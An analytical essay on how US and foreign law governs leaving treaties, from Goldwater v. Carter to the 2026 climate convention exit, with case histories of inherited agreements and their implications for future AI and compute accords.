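The US Constitution does not mention ending a treaty, and the Supreme Court has considered the issue only once. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The Senate had approved that treaty, which let either side leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. *Treaty Exit in the United States* (2017) recounts that the District Court agreed with them but the Court of Appeals reversed the decision.

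The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) less than three weeks before the defence treaty was due to end. Six of the nine justices voted to have the complaint dismissed but did not agree on why.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of the six, called the dispute a "political question", which courts must leave to the president and Congress. The Constitution gave no rule for ending treaties, and different treaties might call for different procedures, so he saw no legal standard to apply. He added that Congress has its own ways to resist a president. He said the 1952 steel seizure case was different because private companies had brought it and the action they challenged had large effects inside the United States. The effects of ending the Taiwan treaty were, as far as he could tell, entirely external. A president who left a compute cap could not rely on that distinction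 so easily.

Justice Lewis Powell also voted to dismiss the case but rejected Rehnquist's reasoning. He thought that deciding who can end a treaty only required the court to interpret the Constitution in the normal way. He gave the example of a president who put a defence treaty into effect after the Senate had rejected it. Under Rehnquist's reasoning, the courts could not decide that case either, although the Constitution plainly answers it. Powell voted to dismiss because Congress had not acted. The Senate had debated a resolution on ending defence treaties but never took a final vote on it. Powell wrote that the court would have had a duty to decide if Congress had formally challenged Carter.

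Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument first. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that the Constitution leaves recognising foreign governments to the president and that ending the treaty was a necessary part of recognising the government in Beijing. His reasoning would not help a president who wanted to leave an AI treaty, because leaving one has nothing to do with recognising a government.

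The court also vacated the Court of Appeals judgment in Carter's favor, so the appeals ruling is not a precedent. Only four justices supported Rehnquist's opinion, but lower courts have followed it. In 2002 a district court dismissed a challenge by Representative Dennis Kucinich to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### The Open Skies opinion and its critics

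In the nineteenth century, Congress often authorised or instructed American presidents to give notice that the United States was leaving a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). When Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to comply. A president first ended part of a treaty alone in 1899, and acting alone became the norm during the twentieth century. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) counts at least 12 major agreements that the first Trump administration left unilaterally, including five Senate-approved treaties.

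For most of that period the executive branch claimed only that a president could act alone if Congress had not restricted the withdrawal. It went further with the Open Skies Treaty, which allows its parties to fly unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. In December 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the president had decided to leave and would not wait the 120 days.

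The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended this in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The opinion argued that the Constitution gives the president the executive power, which includes carrying out treaties, and makes the president the only person who can speak for the country in diplomacy. Using a treaty's exit clause is both a way of carrying out the treaty and a diplomatic message. The opinion concluded that the decision belongs to the president alone, so Congress can't forbid it or even delay it, as the 120-day rule would have done by stretching a six-month exit to ten months.

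The opinion's main precedent was *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace in their passports. The court held that only the president can recognise foreign states, and that Congress could not make the president contradict a decision on recognition. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that the country must likewise take a single position on leaving treaties.

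This comparison is weak because the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a share in making treaties but gives Congress no similar share in recognising states. The court in *Zivotofsky* also declined to accept an exclusive presidential power over diplomacy in general. The nineteenth-century practice is hard to explain if the decision to leave a treaty always belonged to the president alone.

A better argument supports the more modest claim that presidents can leave a treaty when Congress has set no limits. Presidents can dismiss many officials whom the Senate confirmed, and they have withdrawn from treaties on their own for more than a century, mostly without formal opposition. Most scholars accept this claim. So does the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, provided that international law allows the exit and neither Congress nor the Senate has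 restricted it. The Open Skies opinion cites the *Restatement*, but the *Restatement* does not support the opinion's claim that Congress is powerless.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, rejects even the modest claim. His "mirror principle", set out in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, requires Congress to be about as involved in leaving an agreement as it was in making it. The principle would prevent presidents from casually undoing what two-thirds of the Senate approved, but no court has adopted it, and it would make many past withdrawals unconstitutional.

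Congress took no formal action over Open Skies, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

### The NATO statute

Three years later Congress passed what appears to be the first law forbidding a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024 bars the president from suspending, ending or withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. It also bars funding for an unauthorised withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting.

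A court would have more reason to hear a case under this statute than the Supreme Court had in *Goldwater*, because Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell found missing. The Supreme Court also held in 2012, in an earlier round of the Jerusalem litigation, that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the statute concerns foreign policy.

A challenger would still need standing, the right to sue, which normally requires a personal and concrete injury. Individual members of Congress have often failed this test because a president who ignores Congress injures the whole institution. The Senate's version of the bill included a way to authorise a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but the final text left it out. Companies might have a better chance of establishing standing. The Congressional Research Service notes that other statutes simplify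 exports to NATO countries, and a firm that lost such an advantage could try to sue. American chipmakers might be able to do the same if a statute gave them easier licences under a compute accord.

If a court reached the merits, it would probably apply Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power from the steel seizure case. A president who defied the NATO statute would be in the category where that power is weakest, and could win only by proving that the power to withdraw is the president's alone. Congress has the better case under current precedents.

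### The climate convention

The most recent test involves the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which no such statute protects. The Senate approved it without opposition in 1992. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave it, along with 65 other organisations and bodies.

The order, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no particular provision or statute. It calls continued membership contrary to American interests. It also defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding, so it was unclear at first whether the United States would formally leave the treaty. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) settled this by recording an American notice of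 withdrawal on 27 February 2026. The United States remains a party until the notice takes effect on 27 February 2027.

Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argued that the United States must leave the UN climate treaty by the process it used to join (Volcovici, 2026, *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*). Su said in January that the group was considering a lawsuit. Nobody appears to have challenged the withdrawal directly by early December 2026.

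A challenger would struggle to establish standing. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Koh said that climate change harms everyone, which makes it hard for one person to show an unusual injury. A state such as California could point to the cost of floods, but the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, so the state could not easily link that cost to the withdrawal. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, expected courts either to call the case a political question or to side with Trump.

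The withdrawal has also come up in another case, over a New York law that makes energy companies pay for greenhouse gas emissions. The Justice Department had argued that the law conflicts with American foreign policy. New York replied that leaving the convention weakens that argument, while the department says leaving strengthens it, according to E&E News' *DOJ*. The court can resolve that dispute without deciding who may end a treaty.

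On the merits, Trump has a fairly strong case for leaving the UN climate convention. The convention lets a party leave on a year's notice, and Congress has not restricted the exit. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) places the decision in Justice Jackson's uncertain middle category of presidential power, where Congress's silence tends to help the president. Opponents can cite Congress's continued funding of the convention's work, but that is much weaker evidence that Congress opposes withdrawal than a law against it would be.

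### Rejoining without a new vote

Rejoining is simple under international law. A state rejoins the convention 90 days after depositing a new instrument, and it can rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing another. A president who took office in January 2029 could therefore bring the United States back into both within about four months.

American law is less clear. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the Senate's 1992 consent remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it, so a later president could use it to rejoin. Nevitt and Patel agree, because the Senate's resolution doesn't limit its consent to a single, uninterrupted membership. A president could also ask the Senate for a new vote, seek approval from both houses, or try to rejoin on presidential authority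 alone.

Others doubt that the Senate's original vote would be enough to rejoin. A lawyer quoted in SEEC's *US Will Stand Alone Outside World's Climate Treaty* warns that rejoining may be extremely difficult without the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Rademaker (2021) examined similar theories for rejoining the Open Skies Treaty and found some legally unsupportable and others impractical. The Biden administration chose not to rejoin that treaty, so nobody tested the theories.

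Biniaz and Galbraith have the better reading of the resolution's text, though a senator could fairly object that the Senate in 1992 was voting on a single ratification, not on permanent permission to rejoin. Courts are reluctant to review withdrawals, and that reluctance would probably also protect a president who rejoined.

The theory would be of little use for a compute treaty between only the United States and China, because after either country left, a later American president would have nothing to rejoin unless China agreed to revive the treaty. If the treaty had many parties, however, the United States might be able to leave and later rejoin on the basis of a single vote of 67 senators.

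### Courts that required parliament, or might have

After the British referendum of June 2016, ministers planned to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union without first getting an act of Parliament. Gina Miller sued, and in *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that they needed one.

The majority accepted that British ministers can normally make and leave treaties by themselves, because treaties do not change domestic law. But an act of 1972 had made EU law part of British law, so leaving the EU would cut off that source of law and remove rights that people held under it. The majority held that only Parliament could authorise such a change. The dissenters thought that the 1972 act gave effect to EU law only while Britain was a member, so ministers could end the membership without altering the act. Parliament passed a short act in March 2017, and the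 government gave notice that month.

*Miller* would therefore protect few AI agreements. If Britain ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention and complied through its existing laws, ministers could probably leave without a vote in Parliament. Doing so would be harder if Parliament had passed an act giving people new rights that depended on the convention.

The High Court in Pretoria reached a broader conclusion in *Democratic Alliance* (2017). In October 2016 South Africa's government notified the UN, without asking parliament, that it was leaving the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties but does not mention withdrawal. The court reasoned that if parliament decides whether a treaty binds the country, the executive cannot end that obligation alone. A domestic law implementing the treaty was also still in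 force, but the court relied mainly on parliament's power of approval, so its reasoning could also apply to a treaty that gave nobody any rights. The government revoked its notice in March 2017, as the court had ordered, and South Africa remained a party.

President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in March 2018 that the Philippines would leave the Rome Statute. Senator Francis Pangilinan and others sued, but the withdrawal took effect in March 2019, while the case was pending. In *Pangilinan v. Cayetano* (2021) the Supreme Court dismissed the petitions, mainly because the withdrawal was already complete. As guidance for later cases, it said that a president cannot leave a treaty alone if a statute authorised the treaty, or if the Senate required a vote on withdrawal when it gave its consent. The Senate had attached no such condition to the Rome Statute.

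American courts need not follow any of these rulings. The South African reasoning is closest to Koh's mirror principle, and the Philippine guidance fits the more common American view that the legislature can restrict an exit if it does so expressly.

### Leaving an AI agreement under each American route

How easily an American president could leave an AI agreement depends partly on how an earlier president made it:

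| Route | Can the president leave without Congress? | Main legal objection |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Yes | None |
| Sole executive agreement | Yes | None; Koh agrees |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably, if Congress set no limit | Congress helped to make it |
| Senate-approved treaty | Probably, if neither Congress nor the Senate set a limit | The Senate consented to it |

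These answers assume that the president follows the agreement's exit clause or has another lawful ground under international law. Without a lawful ground, the president cannot rely on the *Restatement*'s rule, although the executive branch has claimed authority even to breach a treaty.

For congressional-executive agreements, the executive branch relies on a 2018 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel about the North American Free Trade Agreement. Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations* reports that the opinion concluded the president could leave without further legislation, because Congress had approved the agreement without limiting withdrawal. The law under which the president negotiated it also required such agreements to allow termination on due notice. A president would have less support for leaving this way if Congress had approved an AI agreement without an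 exit clause.

Leaving the agreement would not repeal the American law that carried it out. Suppose Congress implements a treaty with China by passing a statute that caps training runs and fines companies that exceed the cap, and a later president withdraws from the treaty. China could no longer demand that the United States observe the cap, but American companies would still have to obey the statute until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had written it to expire with the treaty. The president could weaken enforcement, but a company that relied on this to exceed the cap would take a considerable risk.

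### Why an unlawful notice can still work abroad

If a president withdrew from a compute treaty in defiance of an American statute, China could probably still treat the United States as no longer a party. A president who signs a withdrawal notice doesn't have to prove authority to give it. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention allows a state, in limited cases, to argue that its consent to a treaty is invalid because it violated the state's own law, but the Convention has no equivalent for withdrawal. In *Goldwater*, Blackmun wrote that a notice "surely has no legal effect" if the president lacks the power to give it, but he was discussing American law.

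Hannah Woolaver argues in *From Joining to Leaving* (2019) that domestic law should also affect whether a withdrawal is valid internationally. Her position has some appeal, since it is odd for international law to protect parliament's role in joining, however narrowly, and ignore it in leaving. But if the test in Article 46 were applied to withdrawal, most challenges would still fail, because the violation would have to be obvious to other states. The strongest challenge would be to a withdrawal from NATO in defiance of section 1250A. Even then, the president could cite the Open Skies opinion to argue that the statute was unconstitutional, and a foreign ministry could hardly be expected to settle that argument.

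Domestic courts can therefore do the most before the notice period ends, while the state can still revoke its notice. The South African court ruled four months and three days after the government notified the UN, which was early enough only because the Rome Statute requires a year's notice. South Africa would have left the treaty before the ruling under the four-month period that Finke proposes for a compute treaty, or under the shorter one in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

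## What later governments did with agreements they inherited

A new government's legal right to leave an agreement does not reliably predict whether it will leave. Ronald Reagan carried out one agreement that his lawyers thought he could repudiate, and for years kept within the limits of another that the United States had never ratified. Donald Trump withdrew from an arms treaty that 93 senators had approved.

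### How long American agreements last

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements last. The study used agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements that bind the United States. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended if it was on the list one year and missing the next.

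Nyarko used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the coming year. The method can include agreements that had not ended when the data stopped. In any given year, treaties were less likely to end than executive agreements. The difference remained after Nyarko adjusted for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether the parties shared control of the government.

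Nyarko concludes that a treaty signals a stronger commitment, which would help explain why presidents still go to the Senate when an ordinary act of Congress can do nearly the same job. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, compares the puzzle to a company that sells one kitchen knife for $2,000 and a similar, mass-produced one for $100.

But presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate, and they may send the ones both parties already support, which would probably last whatever their form. Adjusting for subject and partner reduces this problem, but it can't account for political support that the data don't record. If an accord on testing AI models won 67 Senate votes and then lasted thirty years, it would be hard to tell whether the vote had protected it or only reflected its popularity.

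Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes a different objection, that Nyarko ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The United States sold surplus farm goods to Taiwan under four successive executive agreements, the last in 1967, and adjusted the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko would count these as four agreements that ended, although the cooperation continued.

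A fixed term can make cooperation possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The fixed term let them all sign and bargain again later, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

Koremenos also has a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which include the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date. This is a serious problem for Nyarko's interpretation, because an agreement that expires on schedule hasn't failed. The finding doesn't show that the treaty form has no effect, though, since Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration added.

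American and Russian arms control treaties have dropped off the list of treaties in force, some because they were replaced and one because it expired. Finke traces how the two countries replaced the START treaty of 1991 with a second treaty on strategic weapons, and then replaced that one with New START in 2010. Joe Biden extended New START for five years two weeks after taking office. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

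Neither scholar measured what happens when a government changes. An agreement that expires under the president who signed it counts as ended, just like one that a hostile successor abandons. Nyarko's comparison also excludes political commitments, a large gap for AI because most AI accords so far are of that kind. Evidence on both changes of government and political commitments therefore has to come from individual cases.

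| Agreement | Legal form for the United States | Approval in Congress | Presidents who inherited it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Signed treaty, never ratified | The Senate never voted | Reagan | Largely observed until 1986 |
| Algiers Accords (1981) | Executive agreement | No vote | Reagan | Carried out |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Senate-approved treaty | Senate, 93 to 5 | Five, from George H. W. Bush to Trump | Left in 2019 |
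| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Signed treaty, never ratified | Never sent to the Senate | George W. Bush | Rejected in 2001 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | Opponents failed to block it | Trump | Dropped in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Executive agreement | No vote | Trump, Biden, Trump | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

### The Algiers Accords

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The United States and Iran settled the crisis on 19 January 1981, Jimmy Carter's last full day as president, through two declarations issued by Algeria, which had mediated. The next day, when Ronald Reagan took office, Iran released the 52 Americans it still held.

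The United States promised to return the Iranian assets it had frozen and to end the lawsuits against Iran in American courts. There were more than 300 such lawsuits, according to a law firm's memorandum in a file the Reagan Library (2024) put online. A new tribunal would decide the claims in those lawsuits instead. Up to $1 billion of Iran's money would go into an account to pay the tribunal's awards, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The hostages could not sue Iran over their captivity.

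Reagan therefore inherited an agreement under which Iran had already released the hostages, which was what Americans most wanted. On 21 January the State Department's spokesman told reporters that the new administration would have to study the agreements before committing itself to them. Algeria was alarmed and asked for an explanation. The State Department replied, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981), that the administration "fully intends to carry out the obligations of the United States", but did not specify what those obligations were.

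A week later, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of Domestic and International Legal Implications of Implementing the Agreement* (1981) found a persuasive argument that the agreement with Iran was void. It relied on Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which makes a treaty void if one side obtained it through a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. If Iran had done this, the agreement had never had legal force, and Reagan was free to repudiate it or keep it.

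The opinion recommended asking the International Court of Justice to confirm any repudiation, which was prudent because courts had hardly ever applied Article 52. The argument was strong on its facts, since the Court had already found that Iran was holding the hostages to put pressure on the United States. It was less certain that holding them amounted to the kind of force the article covers.

Reagan kept the hostage agreement with Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *US. to honor Iranian deal on hostages, Percy says* reported Senator Charles Percy's announcement in February that the president would "fully implement" it. According to a State Department statement in the Reagan Library file, officials had considered how the decision would affect American claimants, policy towards terrorism, Algeria and other third parties, and American interests in the Persian Gulf. They had not found it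 necessary to decide whether the agreements were legally binding. The statement added that the new administration would never have negotiated with Iran for the hostages.

The claimants had a large stake in the deal. According to the law firm's memorandum, claimants other than banks had filed lawsuits for about $3 billion and perhaps had several billion dollars more in claims not yet filed in court. If Reagan had repudiated the deal, the United States could have used the Iranian assets still in the country, but the Office of Legal Counsel valued these at only about $3.2 billion, while the tribunal's awards were not limited to that amount.

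On 24 February Reagan ratified Carter's executive orders and suspended the lawsuits that the tribunal could hear. One company affected was Dames & Moore, which said Iran owed it $3,436,694.30, plus interest, for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It argued that neither president had the power to take its case out of court.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Rehnquist, 1981). An emergency powers statute expressly let the president cancel creditors' claims on Iranian property and order its transfer, but no statute expressly let him suspend the lawsuits. However, presidents had long settled such claims by executive agreement, at least ten times since 1952. Congress had accepted the practice and passed laws to distribute the money, and it had not objected to this settlement.

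The Court stressed that its decision was narrow, but it was enough to let Reagan carry out the agreement. Without it, he might have been unable to do so even if he was willing. The tribunal opened in The Hague and was still hearing disputes between the two governments four decades later.

### SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. He announced in 1980 that the United States would comply anyway as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists.

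Reagan called the SALT II treaty "fatally flawed" during the 1980 campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. In May 1982 he nevertheless said he would do nothing to undercut it while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. FAS calls each side's pledge a "political commitment", which is the right term because the treaty that set the limits was unratified and either government could end its pledge at will.

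The promise held for four more years. It also outlasted three changes of leader in Moscow.

Each new American missile submarine brought the country closer to the SALT II limits, so the navy had to retire older missiles to stay within them. In a statement of June 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking several of the treaty's provisions, but he continued to observe the limits and had an older Poseidon submarine dismantled. He went on observing them after 31 December 1985, when the treaty would have expired. In a statement of April 1986, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the White House denied that the aim was to comply with "an unratified, expired treaty" and said it was to give the Soviet Union time to show restraint of its own.

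On 27 May 1986 Reagan ended the policy. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he repeated that American restraint had always depended on reciprocity. John Poindexter summarised the decision for him in the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, writing that future American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. The United States stayed within the limits for some months because it was retiring two further Poseidon submarines. It exceeded the limits in November 1986, when the air force put another bomber armed with cruise missiles into service.

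SALT II is the most encouraging precedent for AI agreements that are not legally binding, but the American and Soviet governments could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. A government that had promised not to train a model above a certain size would find it much harder to check that its rival was doing the same.

### The INF Treaty

Unlike SALT II, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 entered into force, had no end date, and won Senate approval by 93 votes to 5. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection.

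The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and four changes of American president. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump gave notice in February 2019 without asking the Senate, and the United States left that August, after the six months the treaty required. Scher and colleagues add that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

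The United States had reasons for leaving the INF Treaty beyond a change of government. Two administrations from different parties had concluded that Russia's missile violated the treaty, and NATO supported the American position. China, which was not a party, had also built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. The Senate's 1988 vote to approve the treaty could not solve these problems, and it gave the Senate no say in the withdrawal.

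### Kyoto, Iran and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that required nothing of developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed it. Because the United States had not ratified the protocol, it could reject the emissions limit without breaching the agreement. The Senate's vote, which other governments knew about before the signing, had been a good sign that the United States would not ratify.

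Canada's experience with the same treaty gives more reason to doubt that later governments will comply with what earlier ones ratified. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified Kyoto in December 2002 after a vote in the House of Commons. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and made little effort to meet the target. In 2007 the opposition parties, which together had a majority, passed an act that required the government to plan for compliance. The government admitted in its plans that it would miss the target, and the Federal Court held in 2008 that judges could not enforce the act's main duties. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. Parliament, by then with a Conservative majority, repealed the act in June 2012, and Canada left the treaty that December.

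The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The participants were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Nobody signed it, and the State Department told Congress that it rested on political commitments. A law of May 2015 gave Congress time to review the deal, but opponents in the Senate lacked the 60 votes needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote.

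In March 2015, during the nuclear negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that, without approval from Congress, the deal would be a mere executive agreement that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it this way would violate international law.

The senators correctly foresaw that a later president might drop the deal, but they were not quite right about the law. Zarif would have had the better argument if the deal had been an executive agreement, but it was only a political commitment. Trump withdrew from it on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear promises.

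Critics replied that he had defied the UN Security Council, which had endorsed the deal. But the resolution mostly "called upon" states to support the deal, which is weaker wording than the Council uses to impose an obligation.

The deal's structure also made it easy to leave. Congress had not repealed the American sanctions, so the president had to waive them again every few months, and Trump needed only to stop signing the waivers. A successor who regrets a withdrawal can't always undo it. Biden spent more than a year in talks to revive the deal, but by then Iran had gone far beyond the old limits and wanted guarantees against another American exit.

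The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, although it doesn't oblige states to meet the emissions targets they set for themselves. Barack Obama joined it in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he would leave, but under the agreement's notice rules the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, with effect from 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again within a week of returning to office in January 2025. The initial three-year bar on giving notice had passed, so the second exit took only a year. It took effect in January 2026, the same month he ordered the country to leave the parent climate convention.

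The United States remained in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after Trump announced its withdrawal in 2017, but the long exit process preserved little else. Trump stopped work on the American emissions target on the day of the announcement. He also stopped payments to the UN's Green Climate Fund. Neither step clearly broke a duty in the agreement, because its drafters had kept the targets non-binding partly so that a president could join without the Senate's approval.

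### AI accords between the Biden and Trump administrations

The Biden administration left behind several AI accords and plans in January 2025. None is known to have created a binding obligation between states, so Trump could have dropped them all at once, but he dropped only some.

The most concrete agreement was a memorandum of understanding on AI safety that Britain and the United States signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The US Commerce Department announced that it would take effect immediately. Two weeks after the signing, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, used the language of a political commitment in a statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2024), saying that the two sides "intend" to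 develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to carry out at least one joint test.

Both countries have changed government since they signed the memorandum. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

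The two bodies continued to work together under their new names, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security testing that the bodies had done on their systems. The Technology Prosperity Deal also provided for this cooperation until its suspension. Neither government appears to have ended the 2024 memorandum or renewed it by name, so it is unclear whether the memorandum itself is still operative.

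The international network of AI safety institutes followed a similar course. Governments announced the plan in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election. The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The new administration stayed in the network, though many observers had expected it to leave, especially after it sent no one from the American institute to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

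The renaming may have reflected a real change of purpose, or it may have been a concession to keep the Americans involved. The second explanation seems more likely for the network, whose members had run joint tests from the start and kept doing so. It is less convincing for the American institute, whose instructions changed along with its name.

It is harder to trace what happened to the pledge Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration does not seem to have disowned it, and it is unclear whether the two governments meant the 2026 understanding on military decisions to replace it. American policy has not depended on the pledge. The Pentagon had adopted the same principle in 2022, and in December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise it. Continued human control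 of American nuclear launches would therefore be only weak evidence that the pledge to China had any effect.

The chip arrangements were only plans. In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most others faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years. A country in this group could double its cap by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and security.

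The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule offered a middle group of countries larger caps on AI chips if they signed security agreements with the United States, but no government is known to have signed one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The countries in the middle group had no treaty right to the larger caps. The same week, Trump announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during a visit to the Gulf. He had dropped the uniform system but continued to trade chips for security promises, one country at a time.

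### What predicts survival

In these cases, legal form is a poor guide to which agreements survived a change of government. The Algiers Accords and SALT II both survived a hostile successor, though only the first was binding. The INF Treaty had the strongest legal form and still ended. Form had much more effect on how quickly a government could leave. Trump left the Iran deal on the day he announced the withdrawal, but leaving the Paris Agreement took him almost three and a half years. If the Paris notice period had been three months longer, Biden would have taken office before it ran out and could have revoked the notice.

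Continuing mutual benefit is a better explanation. American claimants needed the tribunal in 1981, and British and American testers gain from each other's work. Reagan observed SALT II while he thought that both sides were holding back, and he stopped when he no longer thought so. But this explanation can become circular, because one can always say that the new government must have found a surviving agreement useful. Governments can also judge the same agreement differently. France, Germany and Britain thought the Iran deal was still working on the day Trump called it worthless. A forecaster would need to know how the next government will judge an agreement, which is most of what the forecaster is trying to predict.

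A useful early sign of whether an agreement will last is what happens if a new president does nothing. The sanctions on Iran would have returned automatically unless the president signed new waivers. Inaction would also have ended compliance with SALT II, though more slowly, because the navy's building programme would have taken the country past the limits. Membership of the Paris Agreement, by contrast, continued until the government sent a letter of withdrawal. An AI agreement that depends on export licences, annual budgets or repeated waivers is closer to the Iran deal, even if its text is stronger.

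Domestic law can help a later government carry out an agreement, but none of these precedents shows it forcing an unwilling government to do so. Reagan was willing to carry out the Algiers Accords, and he could because Congress had already given the president power over Iranian assets and the Supreme Court upheld the steps that no statute expressly authorized. Canada's act is the only statute here that tried to make an unwilling government perform, and it failed because its duties were vague and the judges would not enforce them. A statute that fined companies for exceeding a compute cap would be much harder to ignore, but none of these governments inherited anything like it.

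The harm from leaving an agreement seems to matter most when it falls on people the new government cares about. Repudiating the Algiers Accords would have hurt American creditors and offended Algeria, which had just helped to free the hostages. Leaving the Iran deal cost Boeing a large aircraft order, but much of the other lost business was European. The Trump administration kept the AI testing accords even though leaving them would have done it little harm. Keeping them was also little burden, and renaming an institute let the administration show that its policy had changed without giving up the work.

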